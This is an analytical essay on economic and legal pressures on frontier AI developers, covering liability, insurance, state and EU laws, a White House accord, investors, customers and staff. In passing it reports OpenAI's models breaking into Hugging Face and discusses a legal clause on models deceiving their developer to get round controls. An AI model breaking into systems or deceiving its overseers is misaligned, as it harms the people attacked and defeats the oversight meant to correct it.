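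Negligence and strict liability differ in who pays for accidents that happen despite the best care. These accidents cost other people an expected total of about $1 million per run, which the company has to cover only under strict liability. A job worth $7.5 million would therefore go ahead under negligence, where it costs the company $6.9 million, but not under strict liability, where it costs $7.9 million.

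Negligence is also harder for a court to judge. A judge can easily fault a firm for skipping a check like the one Knight Capital missed, but would find it much harder to decide whether a developer should have studied a model for another year before training the next, when experts disagree about how much that would have helped. Courts often look at what the rest of an industry does, which is a poor guide if competition has made the whole industry hurry. Strict liability avoids these questions, though the victim still has to prove whose system caused the harm.

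In passages that Mowshowitz quotes, Amodei prefers a negligence standard, under which AI companies should pay for harm when they fail to take reasonable care, even if they obeyed AI regulations. Mowshowitz agrees that liability must stay, but thinks it isn't enough on its own.

### When the harm is larger than the company

Suppose a company is worth 100 and its tool could do harm of 10,000, both in millions of dollars. Whatever a court orders, the company can't lose more than 100. If it pays for care out of its income, it chooses *x* to minimise

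*x* + 100e^(−*x*)

The company therefore buys ln(100), or about 4.6, units of care and accepts a 1% chance of failure. The best choice for everyone is ln(10,000), or about 9.2, units, which lowers the chance to 0.01%. The expected harm is 100 under the company's choice and 1 under the best choice. A court could raise the damages to a million without changing the company's choice.

Shavell called this the judgment-proof problem. A company can make it worse by moving its riskiest work into a small subsidiary or by paying its profits out to shareholders, who can lose only what they invested.

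The largest developers are worth far more than $100 million. The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* gives Anthropic's market value as about $1.3 trillion at the end of its first day of trading, so a lawsuit for several billion dollars would be a real threat to its owners. But if someone used a model to start a pandemic that did $13 trillion of damage, the company could pay at most a tenth of it, and probably far less, since its shares would collapse as soon as investors expected the claims. If a catastrophe killed everyone, nobody would be left to sue.

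### Charging for the near miss

The legal scholar Gabriel Weil has proposed that courts make developers pay for catastrophic risk before a catastrophe happens, by awarding punitive damages in cases where the actual harm was small. These payments, which go beyond the victim's own loss, would reflect the catastrophe that the same conduct could have caused and that the company could never have paid for.

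Suppose the carelessness of the company worth 100 causes 200 small accidents, each doing harm of 1, for every catastrophe doing harm of 10,000. After a catastrophe, the company would pay 100 and leave 9,900 unpaid. A court could spread that 9,900 over the small accidents by adding 49.5 to each award. The company would then pay 50.5 per small accident, which it could afford if the accidents were far enough apart, and on average its payments would equal the harm it caused. With only 50 small accidents for every catastrophe, the court would have to add 198 to each award, which is more than the company is worth.

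So the proposal suits dangers that give frequent, small warnings, but it would do little about a model that behaves well until it is powerful enough to do serious harm. Courts would also have to estimate the chance of something that has never happened, and if two experts' estimates differ tenfold, so will the damages based on them.

American law is another obstacle, because courts normally reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct, and the Supreme Court has said that awards of ten or more times the victim's loss will rarely be acceptable. Judges or legislators would have to change these rules to allow an award of nearly 50 times the loss.

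A company that faces such an award for a small accident also has a strong reason to hide the accident. Under Weil's rule, Anthropic would have found it much harder to tell organisations about break-ins they hadn't noticed, unless courts set far lower damages for companies that own up.

Full liability can also make a developer too cautious, because the developer pays for harm to other people without being paid for all the benefits they receive. Suppose a tool earns its developer 10, gives other people benefits worth 30 that they don't pay for, and causes expected harm of 20. Offering the tool would produce a net gain of 20 overall, but a developer liable for all the harm would lose 10.

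### Compulsory insurance

A law could instead require the company worth 100 to buy insurance for the full 10,000 before it runs its tool. If the insurer can see how careful the company is, a fair premium is 100 if the company buys 4.6 units of care and 1 if it buys 9.2. Spending another 4.6 on care saves 99 in premiums, so the company takes the best level of care even though it could not pay the damages itself.

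Compulsory insurance encourages caution only if the insurer can inspect what the company does. Otherwise, the premium won't fall when the company takes more care, and the insurance removes the company's last reason to worry about the damages. For an AI developer, the inspection has to include the models it uses internally.

Insurers can price car insurance because they have records of millions of crashes. They have no such record for AI catastrophes, and one faulty model could produce claims from thousands of customers on the same day. American nuclear operators have a partial solution. Each buys private insurance, and all of them must pay into a shared fund if any plant has a serious accident. This gives every operator a financial reason to care how safely the others run their plants. However, the law caps total liability, so the judgment-proof problem remains for damage above the cap.

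### Four attempts at regulation

Regulators can act before an accident happens. The table compares two American state laws and the European Union's AI Act with a Californian bill that takes a different approach.

| Law or bill | Main requirements for developers of the most capable models | Start | Largest penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Test models, reduce serious risks, protect the models and report serious incidents | August 2025, with fines possible from August 2026 | 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |
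| New York's RAISE Act | Publish a safety framework and report serious incidents within 72 hours | January 2027 | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Illinois SB 315 | Much the same, plus an outside audit every year | January 2028 for most duties | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| California SB 813, as proposed in 2025 | None, but developers could volunteer for certification | Only if it becomes law | Loss of certification |

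According to The Paypers, OpenAI told investors its annualised revenue had reached $50 billion by October 2026. A fine of 3% of that would be $1.5 billion, or 11 days' revenue. The EU calculates fines from the previous financial year's revenue, when OpenAI was much smaller, so the real maximum would be lower. The Act's largest fine, 7% of revenue, is for banned practices such as social scoring. The European Commission can also order a developer to withdraw a model from the European market, which might well cost more than the fine.

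The American fines are tiny by comparison. Anthropic's revenue for the first half of 2026 was $16.3 billion, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026). That is about $90 million a day, so 16 minutes of revenue would cover a $1 million fine and 48 minutes would cover a $3 million one. No company that size would delay a model by a week to avoid such a fine.

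The state laws may still have some effect, because they put more of a developer's conduct on record. A published violation could worry customers or help someone suing the company for negligence. Illinois's SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, doesn't let private citizens sue over a breach of the Act itself, but it preserves their existing rights to sue.

In Illinois, a developer with revenue above $500 million has to publish its own framework for managing catastrophic risks, and can be fined for breaking it. The requirement makes a company's promises more credible, but it also gives the company a reason to promise less, much as Anthropic wrote a separate, less demanding framework for California's SB 53, which is already in force.

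The developer also chooses its own auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. But those conditions don't stop a developer from replacing a strict auditor with a lenient one the next year, as drivers in New York can with garages. CBS News' *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark artificial intelligence accountability bill* quotes a representative of TechNet, a trade group, as objecting that auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards. Accounts conflict on whether New York's law also requires audits. NPR Illinois' *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026) reports that it requires one audit, when a developer first becomes large enough, while Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI* finds no equivalent duty there.

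The reporting duty in Illinois is narrow. A "critical safety incident" generally involves death, injury or harm from a catastrophic risk, which the Act defines as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage. The break-in at Hugging Face caused no harm on that scale. OpenAI would probably have had to report it only under a clause on models that deceive their developer to get round its controls, and only if the deception showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe. That clause excludes tests designed to bring out such behaviour.

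California's SB 813 would reward AI developers for taking care. In its 2025 form, the state would license private bodies to certify developers, who could then use their certificates as a defence if sued over an injury. This gives companies a reason to seek inspection, but certifiers that compete for customers may be tempted to go easy on them. The defence also conflicts with Amodei's view that following the rules shouldn't protect a company that was careless. In July 2026, National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance* listed SB 53, not SB 813, as California's law on frontier AI.

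State lawmakers estimate that California, New York and Illinois make up about 40% of the American AI market, so developers can hardly ignore those states' laws. Congress could still override them. The White House has proposed a federal framework that would do so, according to AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026*, but it hadn't become law by July. Amodei wants federal rules to set a minimum that states can exceed.

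### An accord without penalties

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia, together with OpenAI's president, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Each company agreed to monitor its models, have an internal team check the monitoring, bring in an outside auditor or evaluator, and put a board committee in charge of the results. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* reports that the accord has no legal force, though Trump called it "morally binding". Microsoft's chief executive attended the meeting with Trump but did not sign.

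Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord names no common auditor or testing method. Companies also don't have to publish their auditors' findings. The accord's main effect may be on boards, because directors who have received a written warning will find it harder to claim later that they didn't know.

The accord also does nothing to reduce the reward for being first. Gan estimates that if audits made each of three competing companies raise the share of its computing power used for safety from 5% to 25%, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 54%. The drop would be larger if the companies didn't respond by raising the share used for capability research from 50% to 75%. If they also followed a common rule on speed, the chance would be 4%.

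One company's promise to slow down reduces the risk much less than a rule for all three. If only one slows to the pace the rule would set, the other two cut their research from 50% to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe falls only to 57%. This is the main argument for putting something like Amodei's proposed waiting period into law.

Gan finds another way to remove the reward for getting ahead. If every company published its findings on capabilities immediately, none could gain a lead, and all would slow to the pace set by the common rule. In practice, companies publish late and keep some research private, and foreign rivals could use what they publish. Gan's model also considers only the danger that developers lose control of AI, and leaves out the danger that people use published research to do harm.

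### Investors

Anthropic's stock market listing on 19 November suggests that a reputation for caution doesn't deter investors. The company warned in its prospectus that AI could behave unpredictably and advance faster than anyone's ability to oversee it. WGCU reports that Anthropic still sold far more shares than planned, at a price above its target range.

Shareholders can't easily force Anthropic to hurry. The Korea Times' *What to know about Anthropic's massive IPO as it breaks records* (2026) explains that Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, which has to balance profit against the public good. A separate trust can elect or remove most of the company's board, and special shares give the company's seven founders 50.1% of the votes.

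The structure leaves the founders free to be careful but doesn't require it, and they have their own reasons to care about the share price. Together they own about 10% of the company, which was worth roughly $150 billion at the price of the offering, so a 10% fall would cost them about $1.5 billion. Anthropic also needs enormous sums for computing power, and had already borrowed $6.2 billion, so it can ignore an impatient shareholder more safely than it can ignore future lenders.

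Some investors bear part of the harm a company does to others. Shares in Salesforce, Adobe and Workday fell on the day of Amodei's November essay, after he wrote that Anthropic was replacing outside software with its own, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). A fund that owned the whole market would have made money on Anthropic and lost it on the others. It would also lose money if an AI accident damaged the wider economy, so it has more reason than most shareholders to want caution. But few such funds tell a company how to test its products.

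### Customers

Customers have done little to punish developers for harming other people. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July, and by October the company was telling investors that its growth had sped up since it launched GPT-6 Astra. Buyers may have disapproved of the break-in, but evidently too few left to slow the company's growth.

Customers haven't clearly punished caution either. Anthropic held Mythos back for most of the first half of 2026, and its revenue for those six months was still 1,300% higher than a year earlier. Revenue might have grown faster with Mythos on sale, but the restriction didn't drive away large numbers of customers.

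Business customers may become more demanding as they learn more. According to National Law Review, the new audits and disclosures are likely to affect the contracts companies sign with AI suppliers and the checks they make before signing. A bank that can read a summary of a developer's audit can at least ask about the failures in it, and will probably focus on those that could hurt the bank.

### Staff

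Employees are better placed than customers to notice carelessness, and the best researchers are hard to replace. Some employees have pressed for a slower pace in the open letter "Pacing the Frontier". Signing a letter puts less pressure on a company than resigning, but managers can see from the signatures how many people might support a colleague who refused to go along with something.

Staff don't always side with caution. In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, saying he hadn't been consistently candid with it. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft unless he came back, and he returned within days. Many employees were expecting to sell shares in the company at the time. The episode shows that staff can overturn a decision by the people meant to restrain a chief executive, but the board hadn't accused Altman of neglecting safety, so we can't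 tell from it how staff would respond to a dangerous model.

The Paypers reports that Anthropic's listing was likely to make thousands of current and former employees millionaires on paper. People with that much money can afford to resign on principle. Until they sell their shares, however, they lose money whenever a delay lowers the share price.

### Do safety rules protect the leaders?

Critics suspect that large AI companies want regulation because it would hold back their competitors. Economists call this regulatory capture. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a hostile opinion piece, argues that Amodei's plan would give control of the industry to auditors and institutions with close ties to Anthropic. It cites shared funding and personal relationships, which are much weaker than the control it alleges. These ties would still be a good reason for a government to employ some of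 the testers itself, which Amodei's proposal allows.

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) makes a more moderate objection. He agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, and he wants regulation. But he doesn't think a company that is winning the race and preparing to sell its shares should set the rules.

The usual reply is that rules can apply only to the largest developers. SB 315's heaviest duties begin at $500 million of annual revenue, so a new company can start competing without a team of lawyers, though it will need one if it grows that large. If an audit and the paperwork cost $20 million a year, that is 4% of revenue for a developer at the threshold and 0.04% for one with $50 billion.

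Brivael Le Pogam, a co-founder of the AI video company Argil, argued that exempting small companies and regulating only frontier ones would still let the leaders write the rules and "close the club behind them". In the same remarks, reproduced by Freedom Bunker, he added that Amodei says a lot about aligning AI but nothing about aligning the officials who would control it.

The history of SB 315 gives this worry some support. OpenAI and Anthropic both backed the bill, and CBS News reports that amendments addressed concerns from Anthropic and others. Lawmakers also delayed the start from 2027 to 2028 and made clear that citizens couldn't sue under it. But they kept the audits despite TechNet's opposition, and Republican senators and a safety group had also asked for changes.

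Rules that require expensive paperwork are hardest on companies that have just crossed the threshold for being covered, so the leading companies lose little by supporting them. A compulsory wait before a company uses its most advanced model for research mainly delays the leaders and lets others catch up. Anthropic's support for such a wait is therefore better evidence of sincerity than its support for audits it already commissions.

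### Pressures that reach internal models

A developer can now gain a great deal from a model it never releases, and several of these pressures hardly affect that model.

| Pressure | What it mainly changes | How far it reaches internal use |
|---|---|---|
| Liability | The developer's loss from harm | Only after the model harms someone outside |
| Compulsory insurance | The developer's loss from harm | As far as the insurer can inspect |
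| Waiting period set by law | The reward for being first | Directly |
| Illinois SB 315 | How much regulators can see | Regular risk summaries, which stay confidential |
| EU AI Act | The developer's loss and what regulators can see | Uncertain for a model that never goes on sale |
| White House accord | How much directors can see | In principle, but voluntarily |
| Customers | The reward for being first | Hardly at all |
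| Investors | The developer's access to money | Through what the company discloses |
| Staff | The developer's ability to do the work | Directly |

Illinois will require large developers to send the state a summary of any assessment they make of catastrophic risks from internal use. Summaries are due every three months unless the developer specifies another reasonable schedule. Three months is long enough for a company to finish several models. The summaries are also exempt from freedom of information requests, so customers, investors and rivals can't use them to judge whether a company is being cautious.

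Amodei's proposed law would apply to internal models more directly than SB 315. Until a government adopts something similar, the people most likely to notice a problem with an internal model are the employees who work with it. SB 315 requires large developers to give these employees an anonymous way to report dangers, with monthly updates on the company's response, but only if their job is to assess or manage serious safety incidents. Other employees, such as an engineer who noticed colleagues using a new model for research during a promised waiting period, would have to rely on the state's general whistleblower law.
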